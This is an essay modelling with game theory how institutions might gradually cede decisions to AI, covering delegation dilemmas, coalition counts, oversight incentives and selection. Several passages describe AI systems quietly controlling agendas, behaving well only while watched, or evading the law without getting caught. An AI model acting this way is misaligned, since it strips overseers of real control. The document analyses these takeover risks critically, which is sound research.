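# Can lasting disempowerment be a rational equilibrium? Game-theoretic models of institutions competing with AI

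## What does it mean to say that losing control is an equilibrium?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over economies, governments and cultures piece by piece, as organisations hand more of their work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). It differs from the older scenario in which one AI system seizes power all at once, and it does not require a rebellion or even bad intentions. For example, a bank lets software approve its loans because software is cheaper, and a ministry lets software rank applicants because the queue is long. After enough such steps, the people in charge still hold their offices but make few important decisions.

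Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us state this hypothesis more precisely. The players are *institutions* (firms, states and public agencies), each treated as a single decision-maker. The question is whether every institution could have good reason to hand decisions to AI, even if all end up worse off for it and none can undo the result alone. If so, disempowerment could last without any institution having made a mistake.

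In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed the hypothesis of that name. They argue that institutions serve people partly for explicit reasons, such as citizens' votes and customers' ability to take their money elsewhere, but they rely mostly on implicit ones. Economies, states and cultures have needed human participation to thrive, so an institution that neglected people too badly damaged itself. Kulveit and colleagues hold that only this need has kept societal systems stably in line with human interests. Machines that outcompete people at both labour and thinking would remove it.

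Competition would push decision-makers at every level to use fewer people, because those who refused would in time lose their place to those who did not. In one of the paper's examples, a state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures spread between systems, which makes it harder for people to use one system to rescue another, say by voting to protect jobs. Firms that gain from replacing workers also gain the means to sway politics and public opinion, and can use that influence to gain more. They conclude that the loss of control could be effectively irreversible, that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience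 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

Kulveit and colleagues argue all of this in prose. They specify no payoffs or order of moves, and they solve no game. Without those details, the sentence "those who resist will lose their place" fits several different situations. Every institution might wish that nobody had automated, or be delighted that everybody did. Competition might also weed out the reluctant, whether or not anyone chooses rationally. These situations call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires stating who chooses, what they want and what they get.

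### A dilemma with two institutions

Suppose two rival banks, A and B, must each choose whether loan officers decide who gets credit (the bank *keeps control*) or an AI system does (the bank *cedes control*). The numbers represent everything a bank cares about, both its profit and its ability to steer its own business. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps control | B cedes control |
|---|---|---|
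| **A keeps control** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cedes control** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both banks keep control, each gets 3. If only one cedes control, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The bank that cedes control saves its *oversight cost*, which is what an institution gives up in speed, money or quality by keeping people in charge of its decisions. It also wins customers from its slower rival. If both cede control, neither has an advantage, their directors can no longer steer their loan books, and each gets 1.

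If B keeps control, A gets 3 by keeping control and 4 by ceding it. If B cedes, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by ceding. Ceding is better for A either way, so it is a *dominant strategy*, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The same holds for B, so both cede and get 1 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had kept control.

That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium* (*equilibrium* for short), a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If one bank alone went back to its loan officers, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. The outcome is also a *trap*, an equilibrium that every player likes less than some other outcome they could reach together.

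A game in which the dominant strategies lead to a trap is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (4 here), R is the reward for cooperating together (3), P is the punishment for defecting together (1), and S is the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). Only the order of these payoffs matters for the basic dilemma. A bank's own payoffs give it enough reason to cede, even if it knows nothing about its rival's aims or rationality.

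Every payoff in the table equals 3, plus 1 if the bank itself cedes, minus 3 if its rival does. So ceding always raises a bank's own payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 3. The rival's loss is an *externality*, an effect of a choice that falls on others and that the chooser therefore ignores. If g is the private gain and h is the harm to the rival, each bank's payoff changes by g − h when both cede.

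If g is negative, perhaps because loan officers still judge better than software, keeping control is dominant and no problem arises. If g is positive but smaller than h, the banks are in a prisoner's dilemma. If g is larger than h, ceding is still dominant, but it leaves both banks better off. Both banks hand over decisions in the last two cases, so telling a trap from progress requires an estimate of h as well as watching institutions adopt AI.

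With many players, h becomes hard to see. Suppose each of 101 institutions gains 1 by ceding, and each cession lowers every other institution's payoff by 0.02, too little for any of them to complain about. If all of them cede, each gains 1 but loses 100 × 0.02 = 2, and ends with 2 instead of the 3 it would have had if none had ceded.

The two banks could promise each other to keep their loan officers, but each would gain by breaking the promise. In a *non-cooperative* game, as the encyclopedia article *Game Theory* explains, no mechanism makes agreements binding. People do not always play as the theory predicts. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not defect every time. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that this left open whether defecting was rational in a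 game played only once, because repeated play gives players chances to reward and punish each other.

Suppose a bank that cedes control alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because depositors distrust the only bank in town without loan officers. If its rival keeps control, a bank now gets 3 for keeping control and 2 for ceding it; if the rival cedes, it still gets 0 for keeping and 1 for ceding. This change turns the dilemma into a *coordination game*, which has several equilibria (here, both keep or both cede) and in which each player's best choice depends on what it expects of the others. If A thinks that B will keep control with probability p, then keeping is worth 3p to A and ceding is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A keeps control when p is above one half. An assurance that would be worthless in the dilemma can work here, because neither bank wants to break its promise once each believes that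 the other will leave its people in charge.

It can be hard to tell which of the two games a real dispute resembles. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. Which game this is depends on whether each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. If so, they are in a coordination game, and credible assurance could keep people in command. If each side wants the weapons regardless, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance won't work without enforcement.

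The trap in each table follows directly from the payoffs the modeller chose (4, 3, 1 and 0), so neither table is evidence about real banks or armies. A fuller model is more useful because it derives such payoffs from assumptions about costs, technology and markets, which a critic can dispute one at a time.

### Formal and real authority

The banks in the example lose control, which an institution can do without losing any of its rights. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over the board but hardly control it. Top executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp what their divisions send them.

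In their model, a principal (the boss) learns enough to judge the available projects with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she prefers. An uninformed principal does best to accept an informed subordinate's proposal, since overruling it could leave her with a worse project. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

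If an AI system takes the subordinate's place and is always informed (e = 1), the share of decisions it really makes is 1 − E. A credit committee with time to examine half its files decides those, and the system decides the rest. If the number of files grows fivefold while the committee's hours stay the same, the committee examines a tenth and the system decides nine in ten, without any change to the bank's charter. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, and software that works faster than its supervisors creates both.

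*Disempowerment* is the loss of the practical ability to shape important outcomes, even where legal authority remains. Lawmaking shows why we can't identify it from formal rules alone. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, recounts that local lawmakers in Brazil passed the first law written entirely by AI in 2023, and that a fifth of state-level legislative staff in the United States soon reported using AI. The legislators kept their votes, but whether they kept real authority depends on how well they could judge the text, which adoption figures don't measure. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears people will no longer understand finance, politics or science within five to twenty years. In the model, this would mean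 E falling towards zero in many institutions at once.

Accepting a well-informed subordinate's advice is often sensible, however, and a principal who can still inform herself can take the decision back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do not count delegation alone as permanent disempowerment, because people may retain effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They define disempowerment as permanent only when humanity has lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. They add that each step, from transferred authority to eroded agency to lost means of recovery, needs its own argument.

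### Counting decisive coalitions

Real authority is hard to measure in a single office and harder across a society. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND propose a measure from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions.

The measure uses coalitions, which are sets of members of a deciding group. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, whatever the rest want. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. For voting bodies, *Satisfaction in societies with opinion leaders and mediators* (2014) gives the standard formal version, a pair (V, W) in which V is the set of players and W is the set of winning coalitions. A winning coalition must still win when more players join it, so a list of the minimal coalitions describes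 the whole voting rule.

Moon and Boudreaux track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many of their members are human. A committee that decides by simple majority illustrates all three.

| Members | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 people, 2 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
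| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

At the start, any three people on the committee can carry a decision. The committee then gives votes to two AI systems, a step Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement. The minimal coalitions become larger and more numerous, which looks like broader participation, but only one in seven consists of people alone. Next comes human disenfranchisement, when two people retire and nobody replaces them. The remaining three can now get their way without an AI vote only if they all agree. Finally, a third AI system takes over one of their seats. Although no step has changed more than two seats, the AI systems can now make decisions without any human vote, and people can no longer decide anything by themselves.

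The table also treats the AI members as independent of one another. If the three systems in the last row are copies of one model and always vote alike, they win every vote, and the ten minimal coalitions shrink in practice to one. Moon and Boudreaux identify this situation, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, as the formal end state of the process. If the copies are counted as one member, that member is what *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls a dictator, the sole member of a decisive coalition. Copies hold great power even without a majority, since the two in the third row need to win over only one of the three people.

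The remaining route that Moon and Boudreaux describe, AI agenda control, involves no AI votes. In the five-person example, suppose an AI system cuts twenty proposals to a shortlist of three. Any three people can still adopt a shortlisted proposal. But adopting any of the original twenty now takes three human votes and a place on the shortlist, so every coalition that can pass a proposal must include the AI system. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this route practically invisible because people never learn which options were dropped. An auditor who counts coalitions only over the shortlisted proposals will miss it, so the auditor also needs a record of what the system discarded.

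Having a single minimal coalition in the end state is a sign of concentrated power or strict rules, and neither has to involve AI. A human autocracy has only one, and so does a five-person committee that requires unanimity, since only the whole committee can decide. The number of minimal coalitions therefore helps us assess disempowerment only if we also know who belongs to them.

The count also doesn't explain why anyone would give up a seat, or whether they would regret it. Boudreaux informally explains the motive by saying that each delegation may make perfect sense, even though thousands or millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything. He also gives RAND reasons to expect that the end state would last. The AI systems would have to choose to return power, people might by then lack the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many decision processes would be costly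 and complex. The coalition table cannot settle these claims because they are about institutions. If a ministry outside the committee can still dismiss the AI members, and has staff who could do their work, even the outcome in the table's last row is reversible.

### Who is worse off?

Both banks in the dilemma end up worse off by their own standards, since each would prefer to return to a payoff of 3. Any institution in that position has a reason to look for a way out and would welcome a binding agreement if one were available.

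Suppose instead that both banks get 5 rather than 1 when both cede, while their employees and borrowers lose far more than the banks gain. Ceding is still dominant and the outcome is still an equilibrium, but the banks now prefer it to the alternative. The harm falls on people who make no choices in the game. The state that lives on AI revenue and neglects its citizens may well fit this case, if the people who run it benefit. Closer coordination among the institutions would help the banks when the payoff is 1, but when it is 5 it could make matters worse, because they would coordinate on the outcome that hurts everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues write of the disempowerment of humanity, a phrase that covers both cases.

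Handing control to AI may also leave no losers, at least by anyone's stated preferences. In November 2026 Mills reported in the news outlet Axios that AI leaders were divided over such a handover. People familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic told her that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their argument is an analogy with self-driving cars. People have good reason to drive less once statistics show that the machine is safer. Similarly, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, the argument goes, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke publicly against a handover. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that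 the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

The same day, Amodei rejected the idea of surrendering free will to AI. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he puts legitimacy and self-determination above efficiency and security. He opposes handing governance to AI, but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to let AI carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro reports that Amodei thinks AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes.

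If people want the handover and go on wanting it, then g is larger than h for everyone and there is no trap. The second condition is doubtful, because people would judge the arrangement afterwards with information and options that AI systems had selected for them, and Boudreaux warns that a loss of agency might feel like convenience or relief. His point about accumulation also applies to the distinction between handing over tasks and handing over governance. The distinction is clear enough for any one decision, but a society could hand over only tasks and find that together they amounted to governing. These problems make people's preferences at the time of the handover weak evidence about whether anyone will have lost by it, though they don't refute the case for handing over.

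Only the first of these cases, in which the institutions themselves would rather go back, is a trap for the players. The others may matter as much or more morally, but we cannot tell whether they occur by checking whether institutions are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Four tests

To show that lasting disempowerment can be a rational equilibrium, a model has to pass four tests.

1. **Is each choice rational?** Every institution must do best, by its own payoffs, to cede control given what the others do. Error, fashion or the weeding out of reluctant firms can spread AI decision-making too, but they are different explanations.

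2. **Is the result worse for the players?** The comparison has to be with an outcome that the institutions could actually reach together. Harm to workers or citizens counts here only so far as it enters the institutions' own payoffs.

3. **Does it persist?** An equilibrium may vanish as soon as the payoffs change. If customers began to insist on human judgement and g turned negative, the two banks would bring back their loan officers the next morning, provided that anyone still knew how to do the job. An equilibrium is *persistent* if it survives small shocks and remains, or is very costly to leave, after its causes are gone.

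4. **Is control what the players lose, or only income?** Two banks in a price war can face the same 4, 3, 1 and 0 while their directors remain firmly in charge. A model in which competition drives down profits or wages becomes a model of disempowerment only with a further step, from losing money to losing the practical ability to decide.

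## Why would an institution give decisions to an agent with different aims?

The two banks gave up control because software was cheaper than loan officers. An institution may also hand decisions to an agent that is no cheaper or wiser than its own staff, because the agent's aims differ from the institution's and rivals know it. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. In their models, a prisoner's dilemma follows from costs and demand.

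### Commitment through an agent

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up the freedom to compromise. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

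An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. The principal may give the agent instructions that nobody can change in time, or may pick an agent with its own reasons to stand firm. A car insurer, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. Either way, the other side must see the commitment and believe that it can't be undone. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands before hearing from each other, the tactic backfires and no sale takes place, even though many prices would have suited both.

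*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) applied the idea to companies. Firm B has a monopoly, and firm A will enter the market only if B would not fight back. Once A has entered, fighting would cost B more than sharing the market, so managers who maximise B's profit would share, and A enters. If A knows that B's managers would rather fight, it stays out and B keeps its monopoly. B can therefore earn more under managers who are not trying to maximise its profit.

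### Two firms choosing quantities

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when both firms can do this. Each owner cares only about profit but leaves output to a manager because only the manager sees demand and costs in time to react. The owners first write contracts that reward their managers for a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers then see both contracts and choose their outputs simultaneously.

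Suppose two firms produce q₁ and q₂, the price is a − q₁ − q₂, each unit costs c to make, and a − c = 1. Firm 1's profit is then q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). A manager who maximises this profit picks q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2. When both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/3 per unit, for a profit of 1/9, or about 0.111.

A manager who also gets paid for revenue behaves as though each unit cost less than it does, say by an amount s. She picks q₁ = (1 + s₁ − q₂)/2, which is more than before at any given output of the rival. Solving for both managers together gives:

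- firm 1's output: (1 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3
- the mark-up: (1 − s₁ − s₂)/3
- firm 1's true profit: the product of the two

Suppose that only firm 1 delegates in this way, so s₂ = 0. Its profit is then (1 + 2s₁)(1 − s₁)/9, which is highest at s₁ = 1/4. Firm 1 produces 1/2, and firm 2's manager responds by cutting output from 1/3 to 1/4. Firm 1 gains from delegating only because firm 2 makes this cut. The mark-up falls to 1/4, so firm 1 earns 0.125 and firm 2 earns 0.0625.

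If firm 2 can delegate too, firm 1's best s₁ is (1 − s₂)/4 and firm 2's best s₂ is (1 − s₁)/4. Both conditions hold when s₁ = s₂ = 1/5. Each firm then produces 0.4 at a mark-up of 0.2 and earns 0.08.

| Firm 1's profit, firm 2's profit | Firm 2 does not delegate | Firm 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 does not delegate** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.0625, 0.125 |
| **Firm 1 delegates** | 0.125, 0.0625 | 0.08, 0.08 |

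This is a prisoner's dilemma, because delegating is better for each firm whatever the other does, yet both end up with 0.08, less than the 0.111 they started with. An owner who alone went back to a profit-maximising manager would earn even less, getting 0.0625 if the rival adjusted its contract in response, or 0.071 if the rival left it at s = 1/5.

Customers benefit from the trap because they get more goods at a lower price, and Fershtman and Judd point out that the market becomes more efficient. The owners lose income and no longer decide how much to produce, but they chose their managers' aims and can choose again when the contracts end. A model of disempowerment would have to add a reason why the owners could not change those aims.

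Whether delegation helps or hurts the firms depends on how they compete. Suppose instead that they sell slightly different products and choose prices. If one firm raises its price, the other's best response is to raise its own, so each owner now wants a manager who is visibly less aggressive. For illustration, let each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own mark-up plus half its rival's. Without delegation, each firm earns 0.444. If only one delegates, it earns 0.446 and its rival earns 0.460. If both delegate, each earns 0.463. Delegation is still the dominant strategy, but now both firms gain and their customers pay higher prices.

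The incentive to delegate also depends on the number of firms. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and in a crowded market one firm's contract barely changes what the others do. In the quantity example, the equilibrium value of s falls from 0.2 with two firms to 0.09 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred. Strategic delegation is therefore a reason for a few large rivals, such as two dominant platforms or two hostile states, to hand over decisions, but it can't explain why thousands of small firms would.

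### Do AI agents make credible commitments?

This works only if firm 2's manager can see the contract and firm 1 can't secretly change it. Suppose firm 2 has cut its output to 1/4 because it expects an aggressive rival. Firm 1's owner would then do best to tell her manager privately to maximise profit. The firm would produce 0.375 and earn 0.141 instead of 0.125. Firm 2 can foresee this, so it has no reason to cut its output if the contract is secret or easy to rewrite.

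According to *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011), Katz showed in 1991 that delegation has no value if rivals do not observe it, and Bagwell showed in 1994 that some noise in observing a first mover's choice is enough to destroy the commitment. Later work restored part of the effect under other assumptions. Fershtman and Judd defend their assumption that managers know one another's incentives by noting that firms seldom change managers' contracts and that managers would learn these incentives through repeated play.

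AI agents look worse than human managers as a means of commitment. An owner can rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that system prompts, the standing instructions that developers add to a user's request, are generally hidden, and that nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising. Even published instructions would therefore not fully reveal its aims. Software that acts faster than anyone can intervene comes closer to a commitment. It resembles one of Schelling's examples, a messenger too far away to receive new orders before time runs out.

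If AI agents did become visible and hard to change, the effect could be stronger than with human managers. An owner has to hire managers from the people available, but can shape an AI agent's preferences much more freely. Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game", in which people choose their agents' aims and the agents then bargain, and they warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. But visibility could also help firms avoid this outcome. Agents that can read each other's source code can commit to cooperate with any agent whose code makes the same commitment, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

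The experiments so far don't show language models becoming more aggressive than the firms they replace. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), models made production and investment decisions in simulated markets where firms choose quantities, and the markets could settle into tacit collusion that kept prices above the competitive level. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) likewise found that agents in two competitive games tended to cooperate when they had the chance, although the results depended on the prompt and the model. Both studies examine how agents play with the aims they already have, so they don't test Fershtman and Judd's prediction about which aims owners would choose for their agents if rivals could see the choice.

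Evidence is mixed on whether delegation makes people more cooperative. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* reports that delegating to AI reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and two related games, where participants treated delegation as a way to earn more. These are the first results from an experiment planned for 3,200 participants. VUB's *How artificial delegates can help us act more socially* reports that people who delegated contributed more to a common good, though their groups did not necessarily do better. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played a three-player bargaining game with different kinds of AI help. They preferred an adviser that left the decisions to them, yet groups earned the most when they could use an AI delegate. So people may be reluctant to give up control even when doing so would benefit everyone, which is the reverse of a prisoner's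 dilemma.

### Approving what nobody has examined

An institution can also lose control when it has no rival to influence. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves what her informed subordinate proposes. She chooses how much to learn, so she might rationally give up some control by choosing to learn less.

Say the principal gets B from her own favourite project and αB, on average, from the subordinate's favourite. The number α measures how closely their aims agree, and it equals 1 if they agree perfectly. With E and e again the probabilities that she and the subordinate are informed, her expected payoff is

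EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort.

The marginal value of a superior's effort to inform herself is (1 − αe)B, because more effort makes her more likely to get her own first choice instead of what the subordinate would have delivered. She gains less from that effort when the subordinate is better informed (higher e) or has aims closer to hers (higher α).

If B = 1 and effort costs E²/2, she chooses E = 1 − αe. With a human subordinate who is informed half the time (e = 0.5) and has α = 0.6, she examines 70% of decisions, and the subordinate actually makes 15% of them. If an AI system that is always informed (e = 1) and has α = 0.9 replaces him, she examines 10%, and the system makes the other 90%.

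Her payoff rises from 0.545 to 0.905, so she is much better off by her own standards even though she has lost most of her real authority. If she has overestimated α and the system's true α is below 0.5, however, a choice that looked rational to her would leave her worse off than she was with her human subordinate, and she would have only one decision in ten from which to discover her mistake.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes a setting where E may be close to zero from the start. Firms can let language models bargain with suppliers they could not afford to negotiate with individually, and the agent's acceptance settles the contract terms. Such a firm takes few decisions away from people, since nobody was negotiating with those suppliers before, but a systematic error by the agent now affects all the contracts at once.

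Aghion and Tirole also explain why a principal might give up formal authority. A subordinate who knows his boss may overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so she may promise not to interfere. An AI system presumably doesn't need this encouragement. If so, institutions have less reason to give the formal right to decide to an AI system than to a human subordinate, and we should expect people to keep formal authority while real authority shifts to AI systems.

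Even an uninformed principal can keep some power. In Aghion and Tirole's example, a principal faces several acceptable projects and one harmful one. If the subordinate can supply verifiable evidence, the principal can refuse to approve any project until he shows which one is harmful. This works only when she can check the evidence herself.

### The cost of paying someone to check

Most institutions employ people to check the AI's work, and those people need an incentive to do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this incentive becomes harder to provide as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a reviewer gains little by looking closely when the AI is almost always right, so the pay needed to keep her alert rises sharply.

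Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An AI system errs with probability p, and a worker's chance of catching the error depends on her effort, which her employer can't observe. Suppose she catches a share e of the errors at a personal cost of e²/2, and receives a reward R whenever the final answer is correct. More effort raises her chance of the reward only when the AI has erred, so she chooses e = pR. To get her to catch half the errors, the employer must set R = 0.5/p. The last column of the table assumes that each uncaught error costs the employer 1,000.

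| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct answer | Value to the employer of catching half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |

The worker's effort costs her 0.125 in every row. But because nearly all answers are correct anyway, the employer pays the reward nearly every time, mostly for the AI's work. Oversight is worth more than it costs the employer at an error rate of 1 in 10, but at 1 in 100 it costs ten times what it is worth, so an employer limited to this kind of contract would rationally stop paying for it.

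Much of this result depends on the model's rule that pay cannot fall below zero. If the employer could fine the worker 500 for each missed error, she would expect to lose only 0.25 per task at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and the oversight would be cheap. Few employees could pay such fines, though professional liability works somewhat like this. More elaborate rewards for accuracy don't solve the problem either, but the general lower bound that Yin and colleagues prove for them rises much more slowly. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it only doubles when the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

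They also propose planting errors as a way out. If the employer deliberately makes the AI fail on 2% of tasks and pays the worker a bonus of 25 for each planted error she catches, she again chooses to catch half of all errors. The expected bonus is 0.25 per task, however reliable the AI becomes. The employer has to know the right answers to the planted tasks, and the worker must not be able to tell those tasks from the rest. The model also assumes that a worker who tries hard enough catches every error. No bonus will help if AI systems come to make mistakes that people can't recognise at all.

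Bastani and Cachon identify a cost of oversight, but an institution can respond to it in several ways. According to Wharton's summary, it can rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, limit adoption, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Competitive pressure may rule out the last two, but showing this would require a further argument about which institutions survive.

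Experiments support the basic mechanism, but unlike the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, someone who stops checking does not necessarily start deferring. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people accept AI recommendations by default when they have too little incentive to verify them, even where their own judgement would have been better. Incentives that adjusted to the situation improved results, but people completed fewer tasks. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people also made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, yet they gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information.

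### A rational equilibrium without a game

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that disempowerment is a "rational equilibrium". In this account, AI systems that select information direct institutions' attention towards visible crises. Human deliberation then looks like an expensive bottleneck, so institutions rationally remove it. As their staff lose the ability to judge, further delegation becomes more attractive, until rebuilding the lost expertise costs more than any institution will pay.

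The formal model behind this has two equations. In the first, human capacity C shrinks each year in proportion to the degree of delegation D and shrinks further if it goes unused:

next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if unused).

In the second, D rises with the pull of visible crises and with the loss of capacity. An institution that delegates fully and stops using its own capacity loses 17% of what remains each year and has about 6% left after fifteen years.

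Neither equation includes payoffs or a player who makes choices, and Sahoo never shows that an institution would do worse by keeping its staff, given what the others do. The word "rational" therefore describes an assumption about why D rises. Sahoo comes close to conceding this by listing the strategic manufacture of outrage among the topics that would need a game-theoretic extension.

The irreversibility is also an assumption. The first equation has no term for training, hiring or anything else that could raise capacity, C, so any positive rate of loss produces a decline. Sahoo varies the rates of loss and takes it as a sign of robustness that the point of no return always arrives, after 8 to 50 years, but this decline is built into the equation. Sahoo also reports that a full set of institutional reforms lets capacity recover, which the published equation can't produce.

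As historical evidence, Sahoo cites a fall in US federal spending on prevention from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Most of that period came before governments could delegate much to AI, and a fall in spending doesn't show whether cutting was anyone's best choice. The figures are also hard to accept. Sahoo says prevention made up about 86% of total federal spending before the fall, but $150 billion is a small fraction of a budget of trillions of dollars.

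The story may still be right, and a game-theoretic model could test its most important step. Sahoo asserts that institutions below some level of capacity will not pay to rebuild it. Deriving that claim would require a model that includes what an institution gains from having its own experts again, what it costs to train them, and what its rivals do in the meantime.

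## Does competition remove institutions that keep people in charge?

Suppose the directors of every bank in a country would rather see their bank shrink than let software approve a loan. Keeping people in charge of loans is then each bank's best choice by its directors' standards, so they all do. A new bank opens that uses software instead of loan officers, lends more cheaply and reinvests its profits. After some decades it may do most of the country's lending, even though the directors of the older banks haven't changed their minds. Decisions have then passed to AI through *selection*, which changes the mix of institutions because some grow and others shrink, whether or not any of them chooses differently.

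### Selection without choice

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, worked out how much selection alone can explain. A market keeps firms that make a profit and removes those that make a loss, whether the result came from reasoning or luck. In one of his examples, thousands of travellers each pick a road out of Chicago at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still carry traffic, even though no traveller planned their route.

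Another of his examples applies almost directly to AI. In it, wages rise, and every employer tells an interviewer that they will keep the same number of workers. Firms that already used less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest and a better chance of surviving. The average firm therefore comes to use less labour, even if no firm has adjusted. Similarly, if every chief executive promised in a survey to keep people in charge, we would learn little about the firms that will exist in thirty years.

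The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to the far future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Beings that use some of their resources for things they value for their own sake, such as art or play, could lose out to beings that devote everything to growth. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, by changing which traits are advantageous.

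*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a scenario, which it labels speculative, in which companies check their AI's work carefully at first but stop after months or years without a correction. They then give the systems open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't. Selection also acts on the AI systems themselves. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to perform better and other firms will copy it.

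That last step depends on who selects. Breeders made dogs more obedient, and buyers could likewise favour AI systems that stay under control. But buyers would need to distinguish these systems from ones that behave well only while someone is watching.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the loss of control as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Once AI sets the pace of business, managers need more AI to keep up. In this account, managers who expect faster rivals to ruin them have a reason to cede control beforehand, so the threat of selection enters their payoffs and makes ceding control rational in the game-theoretic sense. Imitation speeds up the process, since firms that are unsure what works tend to copy whatever successful firms have in common, as Alchian pointed out. If managers don't foresee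 the threat, or would rather shrink than yield to it, only selection can remove the institutions that keep people in charge, and its speed matters a great deal.

### How fast does selection work?

If institutions that cede control grow faster than those that keep it by r a year (r = 0.02 means two percentage points), the ratio of their combined size to that of the others is multiplied by e^(rt) over t years. For their share to rise from 1% to 50%, this ratio has to grow from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/r years, or about 4.6/r.

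| Growth advantage from ceding control | Years for the ceding share to rise from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.4 points a year | 1,150 |
| 2 points a year | 230 |
| 5 points a year | 92 |
| 20 points a year | 23 |

Going from 50% to 99% takes the same number of years again.

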